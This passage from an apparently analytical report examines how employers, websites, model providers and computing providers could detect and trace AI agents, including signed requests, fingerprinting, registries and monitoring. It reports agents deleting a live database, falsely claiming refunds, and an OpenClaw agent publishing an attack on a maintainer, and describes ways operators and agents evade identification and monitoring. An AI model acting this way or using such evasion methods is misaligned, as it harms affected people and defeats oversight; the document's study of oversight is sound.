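These reasons are sensible, but the test involved no employees, so it provides no evidence that notices change what people do. The clerk may read the first notice carefully and click through the next hundred. A record that she acknowledged a notice doesn't prove she read it, either, because any program running under her account, in principle including the agent, could write the same record.

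A notice also comes too late for some errors. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, so an hourly scan would have had little chance of interrupting it. For such actions, the employer needs limits that work whether or not it knows about the agent. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* recommends cutting employees' permissions, since agents usually inherit them. If the clerk can add rows to the accounts but not delete them, the same restriction applies to her script. The article cites a report by the security company Cyera in which 31 per cent of workers could change or delete data, though most never did.

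Scanning employees' laptops is a form of surveillance, even when the employer means well. Agent Detector records the name of a password-like key but not its value, and the host name of a model service but not the full address. Still, hourly results show over time when each person works with an agent, and scans every five minutes would show this in much more detail. The employer should therefore decide in advance how long to keep the results and who may see them.

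European law adds further duties. According to Canale and Soulis, an employer would normally have to justify the scans by its legitimate interest in security, because employees' consent is rarely free enough to be valid. It should also expect to carry out a formal privacy assessment. In France, it would have to tell employees about the detector beforehand and, with 50 or more staff, consult their works council. Meeting these duties takes time, but it also gives the employer a chance to ask employees which agents they use.

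### What official guidance recommends

In September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to aim to reduce unapproved use of AI, known as shadow AI, rather than eliminate it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and should talk openly with staff about the tools they want. The advice cites a figure from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, that 71 per cent of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Both the advice and the figure cover all unapproved AI, including chatbots.

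The NCSC took a similar view before agents became common. Its *Shadow IT* guidance says that employees rarely act out of malice and usually turn to unofficial tools because they are struggling with the approved ones. *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023), an NCSC blog post, adds that technical controls are only part of the solution and that organisations should find out what their staff need. If the wholesaler asked why the clerk wrote her script, it might learn that its accounts software can't read PDFs.

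Employees may also have personal reasons for not disclosing that they use AI. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* notes that some consider AI a form of cheating or worry about looking lazy, and advises employers to make it safe to be open. Mondaq's *Shadow AI*, a legal commentary for personnel departments, warns that punishment tends to make employees hide such use even more.

An employer could combine this approach with scanning to estimate how many agents it is missing. Suppose the wholesaler's staff declare 40 agents, a month of scans finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The scans found half of the declared agents. If they also found half of all the agents, the total is 60, and 10 are on neither list. Robbes and colleagues used the same calculation for hidden coding agents, and it has the same weakness here. Someone who hides an agent from a manager may also hide it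 from a scan, which would make the estimate too low.

Other guidance concerns agents that an organisation has chosen to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim advice from August 2026 that recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). In joint guidance with agencies in other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and monitor them continuously. The wholesaler could apply most of this advice to the clerk's script, but only after finding the script.

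Small firms may have no one to search for agents. In Professional Security's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'*, Jamie Akhtar, who runs the security company CyberSmart, suggests that they ask an outside IT provider to identify unapproved tools. That could suit a wholesaler with 300 laptops. The florist doesn't need help finding her agent, because she commissioned it and knows where it runs.

According to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*, UK ministers are preparing proposals that could require some organisations to monitor their agents' actions, tell others affected by an incident and preserve evidence of what went wrong. The proposals still need consultation and Parliament's approval.

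## Can websites recognise an agent and trace its owner?

An employer can search its own laptops for agents, but a website's operator can examine only the requests the site receives. Suppose the florist's agent also buys stock on the wholesaler's website, which holds flowers for an hour once a visitor puts them in a basket. When the basket page loads slowly, the agent treats its first attempt as a failure and keeps trying, making 40 attempts in all. The repeated holds make the white roses appear sold out to other florists. Because the agent doesn't reach the checkout, it doesn't give the wholesaler a name.

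The wholesaler now needs to know whether the visitor was an agent, which software it was, and who is responsible for it. The first answer lets the wholesaler tell a software fault from a sudden rise in demand for white roses, the second lets it compare the case with others, and the third gives it someone to call. Most kinds of evidence help answer only one or two of these questions.

| Evidence | Is it an agent? | Which software? | Who is responsible? |
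|---|---|---|---|
| Name the browser declares | Only if the operator chose to say so | Claimed, without proof | No |
| Published list of network addresses | If the company uses them only for agents | Often | At most, the company behind the list |
| Signed request | If the signer says so | If the website knows the signer | At most, whoever controls a web address |
| Fingerprint (technical traits and behaviour) | Probably, for familiar agents | Probably, for familiar agents | No |
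| Reading test | Rules out simple scripts, but not people | No | No |
| Customer login | No | No | Usually the account holder |

If the agent had logged in to the florist's customer account, the wholesaler would have known whom to call. But the activity would have looked like the florist repeatedly changing their mind, with no sign that an agent was involved.

### Declared names and network addresses

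A browser's requests normally include a line called the User-Agent, which gives the browser's name and version. A simple Python script usually sends the name of the code library that makes its requests there instead. The library's name shows that a program is visiting, but not whether a language model controls it.

An agent that works through a real browser usually sends that browser's name to websites. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in a draft internet standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that an agent may have to present itself as an ordinary browser for pages to display properly, even if its operator would like websites to recognise it. The name is also just text, so anyone can send any name.

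A website can check the name against the request's network address. The company behind an agent publishes a list of the addresses its agents use, and the website looks for the visitor's address on it. According to *Web Bot Auth* (2026), a post by Prosopo, which sells bot protection, this was adequate when the only well-behaved bots were a handful of search engines. It also depends on the agent's company keeping the list up to date.

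Small operators can't easily join in. Meunier and Major say that a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up, and may come with a bad reputation from its previous users. If the florist's script runs on a rented server, its address belongs to the hosting firm. The wholesaler could find out the firm's name, but that may not identify the florist, because the firm may have thousands of customers.

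Even well-known agents often don't identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index published stable names and IP address ranges, while six sent traffic that imitated an ordinary browser's. For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, who may not know what a User-Agent line is.

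Some companies dispute that an agent working for a person should have to follow the rules for bots. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended ignoring the instructions that websites post for automated visitors by arguing that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. The comparison has some force, since a human assistant who browses the wholesaler's website doesn't have to say whom she works for. But she would probably stop after filling a second basket, while an agent might continue.

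### Signed requests

A signature gives the website something firmer than a name. RFC 9421, an existing internet standard, specifies how to sign parts of a web request. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, apply it to automated visitors in a scheme known as Web Bot Auth. For the florist's agent, it would work as follows:

1. The freelancer generates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays with the agent, and the public key goes into a file on the florist's website.
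2. Before each request, the agent assembles a message, m, that contains at least the name of the site it is visiting and the web address that leads to the key file. It also includes the time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
3. The agent calculates a signature from the message, s = Sign(private key, m).
4. It sends the request with three extra lines: the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the florist's web address.
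5. The wholesaler's website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and tests whether Verify(public key, m, s) is true. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a new signature that passes.

If the test succeeds, the wholesaler knows that the request was signed with a key listed on the florist's website. It can log, limit or block the website's address, much as it would a network address. The 40 baskets would all carry the same web address, so the wholesaler could see that they probably came from one visitor. The florist can replace the key without losing her agent's identity, because the web address stays the same.

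According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the agent is harmless or permitted to do what it is doing. An operator can also abandon one web address and set up another. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, so it is less useful against attackers, but most operators whose agents make mistakes have no reason to hide.

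The minimum signature is weak evidence of what an agent did. It covers the name of the website but not the page or the contents of an order, and someone who intercepted it could reuse it on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. If the agent ordered 240 stems instead of 24 and the florist disputed the number, the signature wouldn't show which number the agent had sent. An operator can choose to sign more, including a digest, a short code calculated from the contents. The draft doesn't require this, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages, but the extra work seems worthwhile for orders.

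When Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index at the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent, of the 30 agents covered, signed its requests. Adoption has since grown. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, check signatures. AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth* also lists Google Cloud Fraud Defense, a bot-detection service announced in May 2026. Both companies have products to promote, but even Lumar calls signing "still niche on the open web". The standard's working group adopted its first draft only in September 2026.

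Signing by default could help small operators a great deal, because they wouldn't have to set anything up. But if a platform signs with its own key, the website learns only which platform sent the request. The platform would then have to work out which of its customers was responsible.

### Fingerprints

A website can also use fingerprinting to try to recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. The method combines many small traits, such as how a program opens an encrypted connection, what screen size its browser reports and how it moves the mouse. Two research teams published tests of fingerprinting in June 2026, mostly on well-known agents.

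In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test websites with a form. They chose six agents by popularity: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Their data covers 1,383 visits by these agents, older automation tools and people. After leaving out the simplest tools, they trained a program on 80 per cent of the visits and tested it on the rest.

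In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) focused more on behaviour. Their website included small puzzles, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. They ran AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers (programs that collect web pages).

The table shows how often each team's program identified the visitor correctly. The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable because the agents and websites differed.

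| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | Not tested alone |
| How the connection is set up | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Information sent with each request | Not tested alone | 82.0% |
| Browser and device details | 93.1% | Not tested alone |
| Behaviour on the page | Not tested | 100% |
| Everything combined | 99.3% | 100% |

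Neither test included a home-made agent. The closest systems tested were open-source frameworks such as AutoGen and Browser Use, which a freelancer might use to build an agent for a client. A website might therefore recognise the framework underneath a home-made agent. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents with identical underlying systems as the same one. If 500 florists used the same framework in the same way, the wholesaler could not use this method to tell whose agent it was dealing with.

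An agent built from scratch would be even harder to recognise. Both programs assigned each visit to a category they had learned, and neither had a category for unfamiliar agents, so they would have labelled the florist's agent as whatever it most resembled, possibly a person.

Where an agent runs also affects how easily websites can recognise it. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents in the cloud were easy to tell apart, because each ran in its own uniform environment. Agents on a user's own computer shared that computer's network address and often its browser, so network evidence alone could not reliably distinguish them from one another or from people. A script on a computer in the florist's shop would be similarly hard to distinguish.

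Identification also takes time. Kang and colleagues achieved a perfect score only after a complete visit. After three requests, their F1 score was just above 0.6 out of 1. The wholesaler might therefore identify the software too late to prevent the empty shelves, though still in time to investigate them.

The test conditions also partly explain the near-perfect scores. Fayolle and colleagues' human visits came from the same two computers as their local agents, and Kang and colleagues' participants used a researcher's laptop, so neither study captured much of the variety in ordinary visitors' devices. Kang and colleagues' program could also use which pages a visitor had opened. Four of the six agents skipped the last puzzle in all 30 runs, but a pattern like that might not help identify agents on a flower wholesaler's website.

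Agents also change quickly. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several of their tools during a four-month study. Kang and colleagues didn't test their program on later versions of the agents.

Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents. If the detector catches 99 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the people, it flags 990 agents and 990 people. If the shop blocked every flagged visitor, it would turn away 990 customers a day. It would do better to store the flag with the visit and consult it only after something has gone wrong, although this would still require collecting details about everyone's devices.

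### Testing for a language model

Some websites welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts that can flood them with junk. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes that these sites look for evidence that a language model is taking part. A signature can't provide this evidence, since an ordinary script can also sign its requests.

The main test is a reading exercise. The website's software fills a hidden template with random names and values to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, followed by a question about it. The software already has the answer because it generated the values. Eight language models were given the same 100 questions and got 96.5 per cent right overall, with individual scores from 85 to 100 per cent. Two scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns scored 21 and 4 per cent.

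The florist's agent would probably pass, because the test depends on the model and not on familiar software. This is an advantage over fingerprinting for home-made agents. But a patient person could presumably pass too, and the answer doesn't identify the agent's owner. Each challenge also took an average of 1,647 tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for), and the typical response took between one and six seconds, depending on the model. An honest operator would have to spend these tokens and this time again at every website that used the test. A correct answer also shows only that a model took part at that moment, so a website would have to repeat the test to provide more assurance.

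Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their ordinary behaviour, using 720 visits to a simulated shop. The visitors included three agents, again all established tools (Browser Use, Playwright MCP and Codex Computer Use), as well as 12 people and several kinds of script. Four statistical methods correctly classified an average of 95.8 per cent of visits involving shopping tasks that weren't in their training data.

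All four methods recognised every human visit, though the test included only 24. The only mistakes were in telling scripts and agents apart. One method labelled 46 of the 360 script visits as agents and another labelled 47, while the best method made no mistakes. Xu and Li consider their dataset small and call for a larger study.

### An agent without a known owner

In February 2026, an agent attracted worldwide attention, but people couldn't establish who owned it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name.

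A post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", and Willison identified its author as an agent running on OpenClaw. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post but calls its author an "alleged" AI agent. The caution was reasonable because people sometimes pose as agents.

In mid-February, somebody came forward as the operator and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. According to Shambaugh's account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator said they had neither told the agent to attack him nor read the post before it went online. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between several companies' models, so no single company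 could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator remained anonymous. Shambaugh had found a few clues about their location and background but chose not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He described the operator as "anonymous and unverifiable". He estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had pretended to be an AI.

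Whatever the cause, an honest mistake would have been just as hard to trace to an owner. The GitHub account linked the code, comments and blog posts to each other, which let Shambaugh reconstruct a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. But outsiders could not trace the account to a person, and they had no logs of what happened outside GitHub. The Melbourne gym had the opposite problem, since the agent used its owner's account and left little sign that an agent was involved.

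The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and came forward only after the story had spread widely. A smaller error, such as forty abandoned baskets of roses, won't get the same publicity.

### Agent cards and registries

An agent card is a published file that describes an agent. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, the card gives details such as the agent's name, provider and abilities, and how to contact it. Staufer and colleagues found support for the protocol in six of the 30 agents they studied, and all six were business platforms. The provider writes the card, so unless somebody checks it, the card is only as reliable as the provider.

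A registry is a list of agents or their cards, kept by an organisation that may check the entries. It works somewhat like a vehicle register. A number plate lets a witness recognise a van they have seen before, but finding its owner requires a record of who owns it. Tracing an agent to a responsible person likewise requires an up-to-date record linking that person to the agent's identifier.

That link can easily break, even if everyone is honest when they register.

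| Entry | The florist's details | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's web address | Key file on the shop's website | She stops paying for the website |
| Responsible person | The florist | She sells the shop, and the new owner keeps the agent |
| Contact | The shop's email address | The agent answers the email |
| Software | The freelancer's script and the name of the model | The freelancer changes the model and forgets the entry |

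The registry should ask for a contact address or phone number that a person answers. Otherwise, a wholesaler that writes to the shop to complain about the agent may get a reply from the agent itself. The registry could test the contact once a year and mark the entry as out of date if no person responds.

For most errors, the wholesaler only needs to get a message to someone who can switch the agent off. A registry could therefore forward complaints while keeping the florist's legal name private, and disclose it only if the harm was serious or she ignored several messages. The florist may find this easier to accept than having her details published beside a list of her agent's mistakes.

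One entry may also not cover everything an agent does. Chan and colleagues warn that agents can start other agents to do parts of a task, and noted in 2024 that there was no method for detecting this. If the florist's agent started a second one to compare prices, the wholesaler could trace the second agent to her only if it used the same key or one linked to the same entry.

### Would identifiers keep small operators out?

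If websites required identifiers, large suppliers could gain an advantage over florists with home-made scripts. Suppose an approved certificate cost $500 a year. It would add about 8 cents to each of the 6,000 runs the florist's agent makes in a year, but only about 0.004 cents to each run for a supplier with a million runs a month. The florist might give up her script and subscribe to the supplier's agent, even if her script made fewer mistakes.

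Such a requirement could also make errors harder to trace, because some small operators would have an incentive to let their agents pass as people. Websites would then know less about them than before.

One possible answer is to make certification free, as Let's Encrypt has done for websites. Since 2015, this non-profit service has issued free certificates that browsers use to confirm that they have a secure connection to the right site. A website's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sets it a task that only someone in control of the site could complete, such as posting a particular file. If the file appears, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate automatically. Small sites can therefore have the same basic security as large ones, and even Kang and colleagues' test site used one of these certificates.

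The process is cheap because it checks only who controls a website, not who that person is. Web Bot Auth already provides much the same assurance for agents. Operators publish their own keys, without paying a fee or making prior arrangements with the sites their agents visit, and Meunier and Major present the scheme as suitable for both small and large agents. A free certificate that repeated this check wouldn't help the wholesaler trace the florist.

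It would be more useful if it also confirmed a working contact. Software can do this cheaply by sending a code to a phone number or email address and waiting for someone to enter it. That would be enough to report 40 abandoned baskets, though it wouldn't prove anyone's identity. Agents that make large payments or order medicines may need a proper identity check, which costs more because somebody has to examine documents. A bank that has already checked its customer could perhaps confirm the result, so that a small operator wouldn't have to pay for a second check.

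A free certificate still wouldn't oblige any website to admit the florist's agent. Meunier and Major leave that decision to each site, and many sites delegate it to a company that filters their traffic. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7 per cent of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Cloudflare runs programmes for recognising bots and agents, and Xu and Li report that its signature checks rely on registered keys. If a company of that size admitted only agents on its own list, it would decide which agents could use many websites, whatever a certificate cost. The rules for joining such lists therefore matter at least as much as the price of a certificate. A fair list would have published criteria, no fee for small operators and a way to appeal.

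Instead of admitting every agent or refusing those it doesn't know, the wholesaler could let anyone read its prices, allow unidentified visitors to hold a few bunches, and ask for a login or a signed request to hold more. It could also limit the share of each flower that anonymous baskets can hold at once. The florist's agent could then fail 40 times in a row without tying up all the white roses.

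## What can model and computing providers see?

The wholesaler's website could record 40 baskets, but not the instructions behind them. The company that runs the agent's model can see much more, because everything the model receives and every action it requests passes through that company's servers as text. It may also serve the agents of a thousand other florists, so it could compare their runs and notice a fault that each shop meets about once a year. But it can recognise only some mistakes from the text, and it may have promised some customers not to keep the text.

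### One run from the provider's side

The order for 24 white roses takes four requests to the model.

| Request | What the provider receives | What the model returns | What the provider can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The florist's instructions, the customer's email and the list of tools | A request to read the row for white roses | The full buckets in the cold room |
| 2 | The same text, plus the number 30 | A request to write 6 | That the florist counts in bunches of ten |
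| 3 | The same text, plus confirmation that the sheet changed | A request to email the customer | Who else relies on the sheet |
| 4 | The same text, plus confirmation that the email went out | A closing message with no tool request | The roses that wilt a week later |

The provider has nearly all the information the agent has, but that isn't enough to detect the stock error. The agent lacked the one fact that would have revealed the mistake, and the provider lacks it too. Someone who read all four requests would see nothing wrong, because the reply was polite and the subtraction was correct.

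A provider also can't see what happens to an action after the request leaves its servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined agents that customers had built on the company's models, but couldn't determine whether the financial trades those agents ordered took place. A person might also have later checked the output of an agent that appeared to work alone. In the florist's case, the provider has only the script's confirmation that the email went out.

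Reconstructing a run is harder than the table suggests, because each request arrives separately and Anthropic has no reliable way to group the requests of customers' agents into sessions. The florist's script would be an easy case, since each request repeats the text of the one before. This repetition is missing when an agent shortens its history as it goes or hands parts of the job to other agents.

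Connecting one run with another matters even more for quiet failures. Suppose the customer who wanted three dozen roses writes on Monday to ask why the shop refused the order when its window was full of roses. The agent answers the shop's email, so the complaint reaches the model provider as the start of a new run. The complaint is probably the best evidence of the stock error that the provider will ever receive, but it is useful only if somebody connects it with the order from the week before.

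### Checking during the run or afterwards

For a model provider, real-time monitoring means running software that inspects each request or reply before passing the reply on. A tool request is only text until the scaffolding carries it out, so a provider could in principle withhold a command to delete a database before it did any harm. Stored logs can't prevent harm, but an investigator can use them to examine a run after learning that it went wrong.

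| Error | Real-time monitoring | Stored logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fills 40 baskets with the same roses | Could catch it, because the same request keeps recurring | Could explain it |
| The agent deletes a live database | Could catch the command, but might not distinguish a live database from a test copy | Could explain it |
| The agent tells a customer it has issued a refund, but never called the refund tool | Could catch it, because the provider has both the claim and the list of calls | Could show how often it happens |
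| The agent takes bunches for stems | Would miss it | Could explain it after a complaint |
| A model update makes many shops' agents slightly worse | Would probably miss it in any single run | Could reveal it, if an analyst compares runs before and after the update |

Chan and colleagues suggest that a provider could pause an agent after an alarm until its user approves the action, much as banks hold suspicious payments. They also want users to be able to ask for a human review. A pause would have spared the wholesaler most of the 40 baskets. But it could also hold up legitimate actions on the morning of Valentine's Day, when the florist's agent might well repeat an action for good reasons and she would be too busy to approve it.

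A provider could also discard each conversation after checking it and keep only a tally, such as the number of refund claims without a matching tool call. The tally would show that something had changed on 3 May, but the provider couldn't use it to find out why or to tell the affected shops which customers to call.

Even stored logs often lack information that an investigator needs. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of activity by GitHub's cloud agents, contains 28,487,431 tool calls from May 2025 to September 2026, nearly all from one product, the Copilot cloud agent. The model's name is missing for 25.3 per cent of sessions, and the text that started the session is often missing too. If the florist's log had the same gaps, it would show that her agent wrote a 6, but not the email that prompted it or which model the agent used.

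### What providers have learned from their own traffic

Several companies have analysed their own records in bulk to study how people use agents. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) used data from Perplexity's Comet browser, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which followed the company's work on autonomy, examined who succeeds with its coding agent.

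| Study | Data | How it protected users | What it reports that bears on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Hundreds of millions of queries from July to October 2025, with two samples of 100,000 users for closer analysis | Anonymised data | Little, since its questions were who uses the agent, how much and for what |
| Anthropic, on autonomy | 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and separate data from Claude Code | A model classified the data; groups with too few customers dropped out | Reasons why people interrupt the agent |
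| Johnston and colleagues | Codex use up to June 2026, with some figures from 3 or 4 per cent of users | Automated classifiers; researchers didn't read messages | Little, since its main findings concern growth, tasks and ways of working |
| Anthropic, on expertise | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, October 2025 to April 2026 | A model classified the transcripts | Rates of success, failure and abandonment |

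The work on expertise comes closest to measuring errors. A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A stricter standard also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. After adjusting for the type of task, Anthropic found that people who seemed to be novices at the task met the stricter standard in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with intermediate skill or better. About 23 per cent of novices' sessions did not succeed even partly, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the more skilled groups.

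In sessions with visible trouble, meaning an error message, a failed test, repeated attempts or an annoyed user, novices gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Small operators may also give up more often, since many are presumably new to agents, but the researchers rated people's grasp of the task, not their experience with software. An accountant who knew how the books should balance could count as an expert without having written any code.

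None of those signs of trouble would have appeared in the run with the white roses, because no tool failed, no test existed, and no person was there to show annoyance. The researchers also excluded agents that run without a person in the conversation, as the florist's does. They describe such agents as a substantial share of activity. They also had no information about what happened after a session ended.

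The data on customers' own agents includes more of the kind of agent this report is about, but is less useful for judging whether they did their work correctly. Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent of tool calls had some human involvement, which is probably an overestimate, and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The florist's agent typically makes three tool calls per run, and one of them is an email to a customer, so by this standard a third of its actions are irreversible.

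Her agent differs so much from the average partly because the researchers sampled tool calls, not agents. A coding agent's run of 300 calls is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as one of her agent's runs, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the calls. Her line of work might not have appeared in the results at all, because the analysis automatically left out any task that only a few customers performed, to protect their privacy. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes the most unusual small agents and any errors peculiar to them.

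A more basic obstacle is that rare errors are hard to find among false alarms. Suppose the provider for the 2,000 shops with a million runs and 200 failures a month has a classifier that catches every failure and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of good runs.

| | Normal month | After failures double |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Good runs flagged | 9,998 | 9,996 |
| Total flagged | 10,198 | 10,396 |

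The total normally varies by about 100 from month to month, so an increase of 198 is suggestive but not conclusive. The provider would need more than three months to collect as much evidence as someone who recognised every failure, with no false alarms, could collect in two days. It could do better by looking for one narrow kind of error, such as claiming a refund without making the refund call, where false alarms should be much rarer.

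Providers could more easily supply the missing denominator for error rates. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask the companies that host models for their total volume of use, broken down by industry and region. These figures would show how fast use was growing in retail, for example, but they wouldn't give the number of runs unless providers found a way to group requests from the same run.

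Each of these studies came from the company whose product it described, sometimes with outside academics. Companies have much weaker reasons to publish how often their products fail than to study how people use them.

### Gaps in a provider's view

Some customers pay for a service on the condition that the provider doesn't keep their data. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cloud companies offered selected customers a version without logs, while still checking for abuse in real time. Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours, for practical reasons. Microsoft's Azure service also let certain customers turn off the safety filters. Those terms may have changed since, but missing logs still make errors hard to investigate. If the florist's agent misread her stock on Friday under a 72-hour limit and the customer complained on Tuesday, the provider would have no logs left to examine.

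Businesses have good reasons to ask providers not to keep logs, such as protecting confidential plans and meeting legal duties to their own customers. They can still keep their own logs, and may be better than the provider at interpreting them. The worst case is that neither keeps logs because each assumes the other does.

Resellers can also limit what a model provider sees. If the 2,000 shops buy access to a model through one reseller, the provider may see a single customer with a million runs a month. It could still notice that failures had doubled, but it couldn't easily tell whether the extra failures were spread across all the shops or came from one. The reseller could tell if it recorded which shop sent each request and had someone to study the records. Stein and colleagues describe a similar split between developing a model and hosting it. For example, when Microsoft hosts a model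 made by the French company Mistral, Microsoft receives the usage data.

An operator can also divide one agent's work among several providers, as the anonymous operator behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh did. The florist's freelancer might do it to save money, using a cheap model to extract the quantity from each email and a better one to update the sheet and write the reply. If the cheap model misses the second line of an email and extracts the wrong quantity, the better model's provider sees no error, because its model correctly used the quantity it was given. Chan and colleagues add that each part of such an agent may seem too insignificant for its provider to monitor.

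An agent that runs on a local model has no model provider to monitor it. But an operator who runs a downloadable model on a rented server still depends on the company that owns the server, so some researchers have considered whether that company could do some of the monitoring.

### Oversight by computing providers

Chan and colleagues propose that companies that rent out computing power should look for customers who appear to run many agents. The provider could then ask these customers to prove that they had taken measures such as logging or agent identifiers. The proposal depends on large deployments being hard to hide, because they use so much computing power, and on their operators usually renting that power, because renting from a large data centre is cheaper than buying and running the hardware.

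Computing providers would miss small agents almost by definition. When the florist's script calls a hosted model, the rented server it runs on does almost no work, because the script spends most of its time waiting for replies. The heavy computation takes place in the model provider's data centre and is billed to the model provider.

Suppose instead that she rents a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most language models, and puts a downloadable model on it. If each of her 2,000 monthly requests takes five seconds, she needs

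2,000 × 5 / 3,600 ≈ 2.8 hours a month.

An operator with a million runs would need about 5,600 hours of processor time, or roughly eight processors running continuously for a month. Even that is unremarkable for a company that rents out thousands of processors. A threshold low enough to include the florist would cover almost every customer, including students and people who edit films.

The amount of computing an agent uses is also a poor guide to the harm its errors could do. A payroll agent that runs for a few minutes once a month can leave 300 people without their wages. Chan and colleagues focus on large deployments because vast numbers of agents could multiply the effect of whatever their operator wants to do. That focus makes sense for deliberate misuse and for a large operator's faults, but it doesn't help with 2,000 unconnected shops whose agents' errors add up, because no single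 shop stands out to the provider.

Lower thresholds would also require more intrusive checks. A computing provider can measure how long a customer's processors run without looking at the customer's data. But to tell a small agent from a small website, it would have to examine what the customer's programs do or whom they contact, which might reveal a good deal about the customer.

### The surveillance objection

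The florist's logs contain who sends roses to whom and what the card says. Her customers gave her that information to get flowers delivered, and most don't know that an AI company also received it. As people hand more work to agents, records of the agents' activity come to resemble records of people's lives. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of what agents do passes through a few companies. A government or a provider could abuse this access, and thieves could steal the records from a provider with poor security.

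*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests what an eavesdropper could learn from encrypted traffic between a user and various specialised agents. The eavesdropper can't read any text and sees only the size and timing of the data, but these patterns differ between agents. An agent that generates an image, for instance, produces a written description, a pause and then a large burst of data, while the data in a text conversation flows fairly evenly.

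The team trained a program on such patterns. Its accuracy was 86.7 per cent in identifying which of 50 agents a person was using, and 94.1 per cent in identifying which of five kinds of activity the agent was performing. The team then examined what a person's choice of agents would reveal about their job. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and used the program to select the three most likely for each user. Random guessing would include the right group 25 per cent of the time if all the groups were equally common.

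| Users | Right group among the top three guesses |
|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users, in occupations more exposed to language models | 73.9% |
| 5,538 simulated users, in all 923 occupations | 58.9% |
| 49 real people with experience of agents | 69.1% |

The simulated users behaved according to official descriptions of their jobs, which real people follow less closely. The result for the participants was based on which agents they preferred, and only 49 people took part. The attack also works best on someone who uses many different agents, so the florist, with her one script, would give away less than a busy office worker. Still, the eavesdropper had only sizes and times. A model provider that stores its customers' text wouldn't need to infer that the florist sells flowers, because it could read that at the start of her standing instructions.

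Monitoring could also give more power to companies that already have a lot. As with compulsory identifiers, small operators might have to switch to approved providers, even if those providers monitor them intrusively. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who needs an agent in a language that the approved companies serve badly. If fewer companies served the market, each could compare more runs, but a faulty update from one of them would also reach more shops.

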